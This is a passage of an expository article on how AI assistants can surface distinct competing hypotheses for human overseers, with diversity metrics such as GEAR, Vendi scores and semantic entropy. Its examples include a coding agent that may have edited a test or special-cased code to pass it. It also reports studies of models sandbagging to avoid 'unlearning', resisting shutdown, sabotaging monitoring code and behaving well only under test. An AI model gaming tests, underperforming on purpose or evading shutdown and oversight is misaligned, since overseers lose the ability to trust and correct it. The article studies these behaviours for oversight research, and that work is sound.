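# Whether AI assistants can surface the competing hypotheses a human overseer needs

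## Why an overseer needs more than one hypothesis

People who supervise AI systems, or rely on them for a judgement, must assess the systems' output or conduct and decide what to do about it. AI safety researchers call them overseers. An overseer's evidence often fits more than one explanation, and an AI assistant can list the candidates. Each candidate is a hypothesis, an explanation or answer that could be true or false. The list helps the overseer if its hypotheses differ in substance and include the true one, but even a long, fluent list can fail to meet either condition.

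The following case is invented. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, reports that a failing test now passes. The overseer has not read the code, and asks an AI assistant what could explain the change. The assistant gives six explanations:

1. The agent fixed the bug.
2. The agent corrected the faulty logic.
3. The agent repaired the defect at its source.
4. The agent edited the test.
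5. The agent special-cased the code to the test inputs, so that it returns the right answers for those inputs only.
6. The failure was intermittent, and the test happened to pass this time.

The first three hypotheses make the same predictions, so they are one hypothesis in three wordings. That leaves four distinct hypotheses, any two of which predict different results for at least one possible check. Three easy checks can distinguish all four.

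| Hypothesis | Compare the test file with its earlier version | Run the new code on fresh inputs | Run the old code on the original test a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed (explanations 1 to 3) | Unchanged | Right answers | Fails every time |
| Test edited | Changed | Wrong answers | Fails every time |
| Code special-cased | Unchanged | Wrong answers | Fails every time |
| Failure intermittent | Unchanged | Wrong answers now and then | Passes on some runs |

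An overseer could not use any of the columns to tell the first explanation from the second or third. Repetition can also mislead an overseer who only skims the list. Half of the entries are good news, and the overseer may mistake this for weight of evidence when it only reflects a habit of phrasing.

### Supervising work that nobody can fully check

An overseer with a free afternoon could settle the matter by reading the agent's code. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when they produce too much work for people to check, or work beyond people's skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The owner cares about how pleased they would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check,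 such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug. A passing test is also quick to check, and code can pass it without doing what the overseer wants.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Besides lacking time, overseers in that position have to get trustworthy information from models they cannot trust, and they have no simple way to be sure that any one of their decisions is correct.

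Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the demanding target that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all of the system's reasons for it and could reflect without limit. In its example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a legal contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly. A well-chosen rival hypothesis helps in the same way because it shows the overseer where to look. However, the document acknowledges that some of a system's reasons may come from statistical patterns that have no short description in words, and a written list of explanations would miss them.

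An overseer who sees only one answer cannot tell from it whether a better one exists. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) imagines someone who asks where to go on holiday and hears only "Alaska". A rival then proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The traveller's passport turns out not to be due in time for Bali, but then it turns out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each stage, the traveller might have felt ready to decide, and the next fact would have changed the decision. Calling an answer the best is a claim about all the alternatives, so a judge (the person or weaker model that gives the verdict in an oversight experiment) cannot test it by studying that answer alone. Even a polished answer can omit something the judge needs to know. For example, an explanation of why a software test passes can be accurate in every sentence and still not mention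 that the test file was edited.

The first answer or figure people see also pulls their later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. Premature closure is the habit of ending the search for explanations as soon as one seems to fit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe two related tendencies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what a person already believes, and automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and neglect signs that it is not. They expect both to matter in practice, because an overseer will often have seen the system's answer before evaluating it. The overseer may also presume that the system is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying for the evaluation.

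Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. In consultancy, which mostly serves as a point of comparison, one system argues for one answer. Other methods split hard work into parts that people can check and then combine the verdicts, though *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether current proposals would work for research tasks that are hard to judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. If none does, most overseers today have only an ordinary assistant and whatever explanations it returns.

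### When the evidence fits several explanations

Several distinct hypotheses fit the overseer's evidence, a situation philosophers of science call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a customer who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but does not show how many the customer bought. If the customer bought at least one of each fruit, four purchases are possible: one orange with eight apples, two with six, three with four, or four with two.

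Those four purchases make up the admissible set, which is all the hypotheses that fit the evidence. The term comes from *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores language models on how much of such a set they can produce. Someone who answers "one orange and eight apples" is correct but has covered only a quarter of the set.

Underdetermination can be transient, lasting only until more evidence arrives, or permanent, meaning no possible evidence would settle the question. It is transient in the coding case, and the list of hypotheses is worth having because checking the test file's history would rule one out or all but confirm it.

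A second form of underdetermination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the physicist Pierre Duhem, explains where the rivals come from. Duhem argued that a hypothesis predicts something only when combined with background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong. Successful predictions depend on assumptions too. The passing test supports "the agent fixed the bug" only if the test has not changed, gives the same result on every run, and uses inputs that the code has not been built around. Each rival on the assistant's list denies one of these assumptions. An overseer can look for missing rivals by writing out further assumptions and denying each in turn. One such assumption is that the test ran at all. Some test software skips a test it cannot load and still shows an overall pass, and none of the six explanations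 covers that.

Outside puzzles, the set of admissible hypotheses has no obvious limit. For example, a cosmic ray could have flipped a bit in memory at the right moment. The overseer needs the live hypotheses, those that fit the evidence so far and are probable enough, or harmful enough if missed, to be worth checking. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a test was edited at 2 per cent, and releasing unfixed code would lead to forty hours of repairs. The expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 40 hours, or 48 minutes, while comparing two versions of a file takes one minute, so the hypothesis is live even though it is improbable. If the chance of the cosmic ray is one in a million, the expected loss is about a seventh of a second, which is too little to justify a check.

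### Chamberlin and Platt

The advice to consider several explanations at once is much older than AI. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how a premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted theory, then a ruling theory. He attributed this to "parental affection" for an explanation one has thought of, which leads people to collect the facts that suit it and neglect the rest without noticing. Chamberlin did not think that holding the theory provisionally was enough protection, because a working hypothesis easily becomes a ruling theory. His remedy was for the investigator to bring up every rational explanation at the outset and become the parent of them all, whether by devising or adopting them.

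Chamberlin warned that several causes may act together. He gave the example of the Great Lakes basins, which old river valleys, glacial excavation and a sagging crust had all helped to form. A geologist who stopped at the first demonstrable cause would miss the others. Similarly, a coding agent may fix the logic for most inputs and special-case the rest. Chamberlin also applied the method to judging other people's conduct. Someone who presumes that an actor is good or bad reads each act in that light, as an overseer might easily do with an agent that has already given fifty honest reports. Chamberlin advised establishing what the actor did before asking which of several possible motives lay behind it.

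Chamberlin worried that people grow attached to hypotheses they came up with themselves. An overseer who receives a list of hypotheses from an assistant came up with none of them, and so might judge them more impartially. But automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated suggestions, can also lead the overseer to favour one hypothesis, particularly if the assistant has marked it as its favourite.

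In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) combined Chamberlin's families of hypotheses with a procedure for testing them. The investigator devises alternative hypotheses, designs a crucial experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that survive. Platt considered a conclusion insecure if it excluded nothing. He also suggested that people privately ask themselves what experiment could disprove their hypothesis, a test he called "The Question." The same experiment could disprove all three of the assistant's first explanations, so this test shows that they are effectively one hypothesis.

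Both methods have drawbacks and critics. Chamberlin conceded that someone who weighs every piece of evidence may hesitate when they should act, and that following a poorer policy steadily can be better than vacillating between better ones. Duhem argued that no experiment tests one hypothesis alone, which counts against Platt's crucial experiments. For example, an unchanged test file rules out tampering with the test only if the test reads no other file that the agent could have altered. A later assessment, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, credits Platt's article with wide influence from ecology to psychology, but also records severe criticism of its history, its philosophy and its idealised picture of the fields it held up as models. The overseer needs only the weaker claim that a check is more informative if its result could differ depending on which of two live hypotheses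 is true.

### Three ways a list can fail

A list of hypotheses can contain repeats, as the assistant's did. Chen and colleagues measure this by uniqueness, the share of proposals that differ from all earlier ones. The assistant's list would score four out of six. The best evidence on repetition comes from benchmarks like theirs, where a program can decide whether two proposals are the same. Free-text explanations are harder to compare because someone must first define "the same". In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) follow Chamberlin and Platt and count two hypotheses as distinct only if they make different predictions about at least one case.

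A list can also be padded with hypotheses that nobody needs to consider, each of which takes up attention. Chen and colleagues measure validity as the share of proposals consistent with the observations, which catches only some of the padding. "Six oranges" fails this test, but the cosmic ray passes because it contradicts none of the observations. Evidence on the rest has to come from experts who rate plausibility and from studies of human decisions that measure how extra options affect the reader.

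The list may also omit the hypothesis that matters. The relevant measure is coverage, which Chen and colleagues call recovery, the share of the admissible set that the list contains. Measuring it requires the complete admissible set, which researchers have only for problems they built themselves. In medicine, doctors can instead use a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Once they have established the true condition, they can check whether the list included it. Debate experiments are also relevant to omission, because the second debater has a motive to name what the first left out.

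Omission is the hardest of these faults for an overseer to notice, because nothing in the list shows what is missing. A longer list makes omission less likely but padding more likely. The overseer also cannot assume that careful thought would fill the gap. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists probably fail to conceive of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, disputes the evidence for that claim and takes up other critics' objection that an individual scientist may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole does not. The objection offers some hope to an overseer who can consult several people and models, provided that they do not all miss the same hypothesis.

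## Deciding when two hypotheses are different

The six explanations of the passing test amount to four hypotheses if those that make the same predictions are counted as one. An overseer who compared them another way could get a different number.

### Wording, mechanism, prediction and action

The list has six entries if we count different wordings as different hypotheses. A program can compare wording with little compute and no knowledge of software, and it will catch an assistant that repeats itself word for word. Text-similarity scores also detect many paraphrases, but they are unreliable for telling whether two sentences state rival hypotheses. "The agent changed the code to fit the test" and "the agent changed the test to fit the code" contain the same words, but only the second describes tampering with the test.

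Another option is to compare mechanisms, the processes that could have produced the result. Chen and colleagues speak of "mechanistically distinct" explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may prefer such games, or bullying or neglect may lead to both. A reader can distinguish these explanations before anyone has devised a test, and the differences suggest what to test. But nothing settles how finely to describe a mechanism. "The agent corrected a comparison" and "the agent corrected a loop" could count as two mechanisms or as two cases of one mechanism, fixing the bug.

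Comparing the predictions of two hypotheses avoids arguments about phrasing, and each difference gives the overseer a check worth running. But the overseer has to decide which checks to consider.

Finally, an overseer can compare the actions the hypotheses call for. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine that a laboratory catches its coding agent planting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming (deliberately working against its overseers) or confused, and the laboratory would need a different fix in each case. Comparing actions lets the overseer ignore differences that do not affect the decision. An overseer who would send the work back whether the agent edited the test or special-cased the code can treat those two hypotheses as one. But a manager deciding whether to keep using the agent may regard an edited test as much worse, so whether two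 hypotheses count as different depends on who is comparing them.

### How GEAR measures a set of hypotheses

He and colleagues developed GEAR, a method that scores hypotheses by comparing their predictions and needs no answer key. In GEAR, an observation is an input with its output, and a hypothesis is a function f, in practice a short program that turns inputs into outputs. The researchers choose a large collection of inputs, the sample space S, and run every program on it. They then score the set of hypotheses on three properties.

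A hypothesis is consistent if it reproduces every observed output. Its generalizability is the share of S for which it gives a definite prediction. For example, suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A table that stores only those three pairs is consistent, and so are the rules "reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1". The table covers three inputs, reversal covers the whole numbers, division covers every number except zero, and the constant rule covers every input. Among consistent hypotheses, He and colleagues prefer the broader one because it can be tested on more inputs.

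Diversity depends on where the predictions differ. Reversal and the constant disagree about the input 2, so a single further observation could separate them. Let P(f) be the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in S. For a set of m hypotheses, GEAR has two measures of diversity:

γ = |P(f₁) ∪ P(f₂) ∪ … ∪ P(fₘ)| ÷ |S|

β = the average, over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of hypotheses f and g, of 1 − |P(f) ∩ P(g)| ÷ |P(f) ∪ P(g)|

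The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. It equals 1 if all the hypotheses agree everywhere and m if no two ever agree. The second, β, is the average dissimilarity between two hypotheses. It ranges from 0 if their predictions are identical to 1 if they never agree.

### The coding case in numbers

The three checks on the coding agent can serve as a small sample space. Each prediction has to be yes or no, so a run on fresh inputs with only an occasional wrong answer counts as a pass.

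| Hypothesis | Was the test file changed? | Does the new code pass on fresh inputs? | Does the old code sometimes pass on reruns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed (three wordings) | No | Yes | No |
| Test edited | Yes | No | No |
| Code special-cased | No | No | No |
| Failure intermittent | No | Yes | Yes |

Every check has a "yes" and a "no" somewhere in its column. That makes six different predictions over three checks, so γ is 2.0.

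β is the average dissimilarity between pairs of entries. "Bug fixed" and "test edited" agree only about the old code, so they share one prediction out of five, and their dissimilarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Pairs that share two predictions have a dissimilarity of 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. "Test edited" and "failure intermittent" share none, so their dissimilarity is 1. The six entries form 15 pairs, whose dissimilarities add up to 7.7, so β is 0.51. Without the two duplicates, there are six pairs with a total of 4.1, and β rises to 0.68. Removing the duplicates leaves γ unchanged.

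An overseer wants the number of different rows, which is four, and neither figure measures that. A yes-or-no check allows only two predictions, so γ could not exceed 2 here even if the list had fifty distinct entries. A list containing only "test edited" and "failure intermittent" would have the same γ. Its β would be 1, better than the full list's, because those two hypotheses disagree on every check.

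That number depends on which checks the overseer can run. Suppose the agent has overwritten the old code and nobody kept a copy. The overseer can no longer run the third check, so "bug fixed" and "failure intermittent" now have identical rows, which leaves three classes. The two hypotheses are still distinct in principle, because a backup would let someone separate them. A count of distinct hypotheses therefore means little without a list of the available checks. The overseer should also keep the intermittent failure in mind, because it could return after release.

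### What nine models produced

He and colleagues gave nine language models 1,500 problems from four puzzle benchmarks, each requiring a rule that fits between one and four examples. The puzzles involved lists of numbers, coloured grids, and objects that switch something on or off. A model wrote its hypothesis as a sentence and a program. It then saw its earlier hypotheses and had to add one with a different underlying principle, continuing until it had produced three bad ones. A hypothesis was bad if its program would not run, if it contradicted an example, or if earlier hypotheses had already made at least 80 per cent of its predictions.

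The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835, or 35 per cent, fitted the examples. Another 28,159 contradicted at least one example, and 4,346 were unusable as code. On average, OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini were consistent 72 and 67 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 25 per cent. They also had average γ scores of about 2.3, while the rest scored 1.4 or less, so their consistent hypotheses mostly agreed with one another. Size made little difference to diversity among the open models. Qwen-2.5-7B had a higher average β than Llama-3.3-70B, but its average was calculated from far fewer consistent hypotheses. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

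Benchmarks that ask a model to infer a rule from examples usually accept one answer. He and colleagues estimate that such grading marks as wrong around 80 per cent of the hypotheses that fit those examples equally well. Many of the rejected rules would fail on further examples, but the model had no evidence against them. When the researchers checked consistent hypotheses against up to four hidden examples, the pass rate fell with each added example but did not collapse. On the on-or-off puzzles, the hypotheses that passed all four still made about 1.5 different predictions per input. Accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many admissible alternatives the model could give an overseer.

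The 80 per cent rule can reject a hypothesis that differs from every earlier one, as the coding case shows. "Code special-cased" agrees with "bug fixed" on the first and third checks and with "test edited" on the second. No earlier hypothesis makes all three predictions, but the rule would reject "code special-cased" because each prediction is already on the list. The second and third wordings of "bug fixed" would already have failed, so this would count as the third bad hypothesis, and the assistant would have to stop before reaching the intermittent failure. The danger is greatest where few answers are possible. The best γ was 1.68 on the on-or-off puzzles and 3.42 on the number lists.

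He and colleagues also used GEAR to train three small models. They trained each model on pairs of hypotheses to prefer the better one, without using an answer key. A hypothesis ranked higher if its code ran, then if it was consistent, and two consistent hypotheses were ranked by GEAR score. Each model then gave three hypotheses for each new problem. With the best training schedule, the share of problems for which at least one hypothesis was right rose from 0.4 to 6.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.8 to 9.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.5 to 9.2 for NextCoder-7B. Much of Llama's gain probably came from learning the required format, which it followed 15 per cent of the time before training and 97 per cent afterwards. The trained models' γ scores lay between 1.05 and 1.18, so their three hypotheses still agreed on most inputs.

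### Predictions from ordinary prose

A computer can run GEAR's hypotheses, but not a prose hypothesis such as "the agent repaired the defect at its source". A person or a model has to work out what the sentence implies for each check, and two readers may disagree. He et al. expect their method to extend to prose only as far as there are reliable ways to derive predictions and judge whether two predictions mean the same thing.

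*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests hypotheses about how two language models differ. The method keeps a hypothesis if a separate model can use it to tell which of the two wrote a response. It groups hypotheses by how they sort the responses, regardless of their wording. Some overlap remains because one hypothesis may combine differences in tone, style and content.

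*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to test explanations of what a model did. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, randomNum(max, min), and gave its range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled the model. Another is that it could not follow the arithmetic. Only the first predicts that renaming the parameters will help. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

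Results like these vary from run to run, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts. Karvonen and colleagues counted an effect as real if the rate of a behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points and as absent if it changed by 15 or less, and they set aside the cases in between. They also had an agent repeat each experiment from a written description of the edit, and about a tenth of the results did not recur. An overseer comparing prose hypotheses should specify the test for a difference as carefully as the hypotheses themselves.

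### Levels of detail

The prediction test merges hypotheses that an overseer should keep apart if it uses too few checks, and splits hypotheses indefinitely if it uses too many. For example, if one check is to read every line the agent changed, "bug fixed" becomes a separate hypothesis for each possible repair.

Medicine has the same problem with diseases and their subtypes. Suppose a doctor lists "pneumonia", "bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" as hypotheses. A laboratory test for bacteria separates the last two, but "pneumonia" makes no definite prediction about the result. One option is to treat the missing prediction as a separate answer, as He and colleagues mention for programs that give no output. "Pneumonia" would then count as a third hypothesis, even though every patient with bacterial pneumonia has pneumonia. A stricter rule would call two hypotheses different only if both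 make predictions and those predictions conflict. "Pneumonia" would then be the same as each subtype while the subtypes differ from each other, so the list would have no definite number of different hypotheses.

The doctor has to decide how specific the hypotheses should be before counting them, and can base that decision on the available actions. Antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but not viral pneumonia, so the list should include these subtypes instead of a general entry for pneumonia. Two species of bacteria that respond to the same antibiotic can share an entry.

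Entries may also belong to different stages of one causal story. The philosopher Harman (1989), in *Competition for Evidential Support*, imagines a detective investigating a man's death. The man may have been strangled or poisoned, his heart may have stopped, or his brain may have lacked oxygen. The detective would normally treat strangling and poisoning as competitors. But strangling kills by depriving the brain of oxygen, so evidence of strangling is not evidence against oxygen deprivation. Similarly, "the agent edited the test" and "the test no longer compares the output with the right answer" sound like different mechanisms, but the edit may have removed the comparison. An overseer can detect such pairs by asking whether one entry could explain how the other came about.

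### Hypotheses that can both be true

Strangling and poisoning compete as explanations of a death even though a murderer could have done both. Because competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, Harman considered it an unsolved problem to say when two hypotheses compete. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that compatible hypotheses can compete to varying degrees, and use simulations to show the limits of assuming that only one can be true. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, discusses a harder case, in which a hypothesis that proposes one cause competes with a hypothesis that combines several causes and therefore seems to entail the first.

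A coding agent could have both edited the test and special-cased the code. The table has no row for that combination, and its predictions (yes, no, no) would match those of "test edited". As a fourth check, the overseer could run the new code on the original test, which should fail if the agent only edited the test and pass if it also special-cased the code. The table's rows are competing hypotheses only if each is taken to mean that nothing else happened. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since four possible causes give fifteen combinations. It is easier to list the causes once and ask how much each contributed.

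Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance, and in 65 per cent of runs the model added a warning to the email. The rate fell to 35 per cent when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3 per cent only when they removed several possible motives together. An overseer who picked any single motive would have been wrong. Testing the motives one by one would not have been enough either, because changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only after stronger motives had been removed.

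### Motives that predict the same behaviour so far

The prediction test is hardest to apply to hypotheses about motive, because several motives can lead to the same act. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data from theories that share all their observable consequences. Rival hypotheses about motive usually fit the same data so far but differ in what they predict, so a new check can tell them apart.

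Gerson and Aditya describe such a check in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document stating that models scoring above 50 per cent would undergo "unlearning" and not be deployed. R1 scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. It might have been protecting itself, or might have concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers rewrote the materials to make the user's intent clearer but kept the consequences, the rate fell to 6.5 per cent with one version and 4.2 per cent with another. If R1 had been protecting itself, the rate should have changed little.

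A check can also distinguish between two motives without ruling out a third. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that its next request would shut it down. When told beforehand to allow the shutdown, it complied at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied every time, even when the researchers warned that they would wipe and replace it. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were the simpler explanation, but they did not rule out self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covered thirteen models and likewise found that their behaviour varied with how clear the instruction was.

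A commenter on the Google DeepMind post proposed instead that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but gives more weight to explicit instructions. This reading predicts the same results in every version of the experiment. The two readings differ over harmful acts that no instruction has forbidden, which the commenter would expect the model to commit if they helped it finish its task. Telling the readings apart would take an experiment that allows such acts, because clearer wording about shutdown could not do it.

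Overseers have no usable check for some motives. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that suspects it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour without saying so, where there may be no clean change to the prompt that reveals the cause. "The model is well behaved" and "the model behaves well when it recognises a test" predict the same result in every test that the model recognises. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines the view that apparent rivals of this sort may be one theory in two formulations. That is true of "the agent fixed the bug" and "the agent corrected the faulty logic", but the two hypotheses about the model are different because they predict different conduct after release.

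In that position, an overseer can go back to comparing mechanisms and actions. If the mechanisms differ, the hypotheses are different, and comparing them can suggest what evidence would separate them, such as records of the model's conduct in ordinary use. The difference is worth keeping on the list if it affects what the overseer should do. For example, the possibility that the model is only behaving well under test is a reason to limit its access and monitor it after release, so the overseer should list that hypothesis separately even though no test result yet favours it.

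## Counting the distinct hypotheses in a list

An overseer with six explanations can compare all 15 pairs by hand. But someone testing whether an assistant usually gives distinct hypotheses may have thousands of pairs to compare, and GEAR cannot run hypotheses written in prose. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are quantities a computer can calculate that should rise with the number of distinct hypotheses. Each proxy measures something easier to check than whether two hypotheses predict different results.

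### Word overlap

The easiest way to compare two texts is to check whether they use the same words. BLEU, a score first used for machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each item in a list against the other items and averages the results. Researchers usually subtract this average from 1, so that a higher number means more diversity.

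No two of the six explanations of the passing test share a three-word sequence. The list would therefore count as completely diverse under a self-BLEU score based on three-word sequences, even though three of the six explanations give the same hypothesis.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which the error reverses a ranking. The task was to write everyday sentences containing the words "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". One set of sentences varied in content, and the other consisted of near-identical paraphrases and reordered wordings. The second set scored as more diverse on Self-BLEU.

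The researchers tested 12 measures on many such pairs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which set in each pair was more diverse. On sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 48.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. But many of these sets contained nonsense or scrambled sentences, which self-BLEU rates as highly diverse. It came closer to the best meaning-based measures on fluent sentences, agreeing with GPT-4o 73.5 per cent of the time against their 80.2 per cent. Assistants mostly write fluently, so this result is the better guide for an overseer.

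### Embeddings and the Vendi score

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The most common score for a whole list of hypotheses is the average dissimilarity of all its pairs, as in GEAR's β.

A list can have high average dissimilarity and still contain duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a model for generating molecules whose outputs were dissimilar on average but included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The model ranked among the most diverse in the comparison by average dissimilarity, but last by Vendi score.

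To calculate the Vendi score of n items, put their pairwise similarities in a table K with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n. The resulting matrix has n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It is an effective number, a count that gives near-duplicates less weight. It equals 1 if all the items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. If the items form groups of exact equivalents with zero similarity between groups, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the list.

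The six explanations form classes of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so with an ideal similarity measure the eigenvalues would be 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The sum in the formula is then 1.2425, which gives a score of 3.46. The score is lower than the number of classes, 4, because one hypothesis takes up half the list. An overseer who only wants to know how many hypotheses there are should count the classes.

Real embeddings never give zero similarity between two explanations of the same event. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, each proposing a different mechanism, and every pair has a similarity of 0.7 because all ten are about the same failing test. One eigenvalue is (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 0.73, and the other nine are each (1 − 0.7)/10, or 0.03. The score is about 3.2, so anyone who read it as a count would conclude that most of the answers were repeats.

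The score also falls only slightly when answers really do repeat a hypothesis. If the ten answers were five hypotheses, each stated twice, with a similarity of 0.9 between the two wordings and 0.7 between different hypotheses, the score would be 2.8, only 12 per cent lower than for ten different hypotheses. Ten wordings of a single hypothesis, also with a similarity of 0.9, would score 1.6. On this topic, the useful range is therefore about 1.6 to 3.2 instead of 1 to 10.

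A Vendi score therefore needs baselines. The evaluator can use the same embedding model to score a list of deliberate paraphrases and a list of hypotheses that a person has confirmed to be distinct, both matching the original list in topic and length. A score of 2.8 is hard to interpret alone, but if the paraphrases score 1.6 and the distinct hypotheses score 3.2, the evaluator can see that it is closer to the score of the distinct list.

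The Vendi score depends on the similarity measure used. Friedman and Dieng used word overlap to score sets of five captions that people had written for the same photograph. The average was 4.88 out of 5 because the captions shared few words, even though they described the same picture. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With one trained on writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise scores highly, so an evaluator should remove implausible hypotheses before measuring diversity.

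Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. The Vendi score's ranking of the collections had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, and Graph Entropy did best at 0.88. They advise against average pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives and gave results that changed with the embedding model. However, all of these tests measured differences between topics, while the hypotheses in an overseer's list share one topic.

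### Grouping by mutual entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences that entail each other mean the same thing, and this gives a way to group answers without choosing a similarity threshold. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find questions on which a model makes up its answers:

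1. They asked the model the same question ten times.
2. A second model checked whether each new answer and the first answer in an existing group entailed each other, given the question. If so, the new answer joined that group, and otherwise it started its own.
3. They added up the probability of the answers in each group and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is high when the probability is spread over many meanings.

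When the answers' probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the answers can replace its probability. For groups of 3, 1, 1 and 1 answers, the entropy is 1.2425, the same sum as in the first Vendi calculation. The exponential of semantic entropy is an effective number of meanings.

The method has trouble with answers at different levels of detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and classified the model as uncertain. It would also separate "the agent fixed the bug" from "the agent fixed the bug by correcting a comparison", so an assistant could raise its hypothesis count by adding a different detail to each restatement.

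Long answers make this worse because two paragraphs rarely entail each other in full. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims and tested each claim separately. Hypotheses can be handled similarly by reducing each explanation to one sentence stating its cause before comparing them. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) applies mutual entailment to causal explanations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) omits it for programming tasks because entailment has no clear meaning for code.

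The order of the answers can also affect the groups, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each group. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tests a similar procedure for code with ten random orderings of the answers. The scores correlated above 0.94 between runs in 10 of 12 settings and above 0.82 in the other two, so order is probably a minor problem.

Even perfect grouping counts only the meanings that appeared in the answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n answers contain k meanings, and f of those meanings appeared only once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f). Ten answers with four meanings, two of which appeared once, give 4 × 10/(10 − 2), or 5. The formula assumes separate attempts at the same question,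 so it does not suit a single list in which the assistant avoids repetition. It also estimates how many meanings the model would eventually produce, which may be far fewer than the evidence allows.

### Asking a language model to judge

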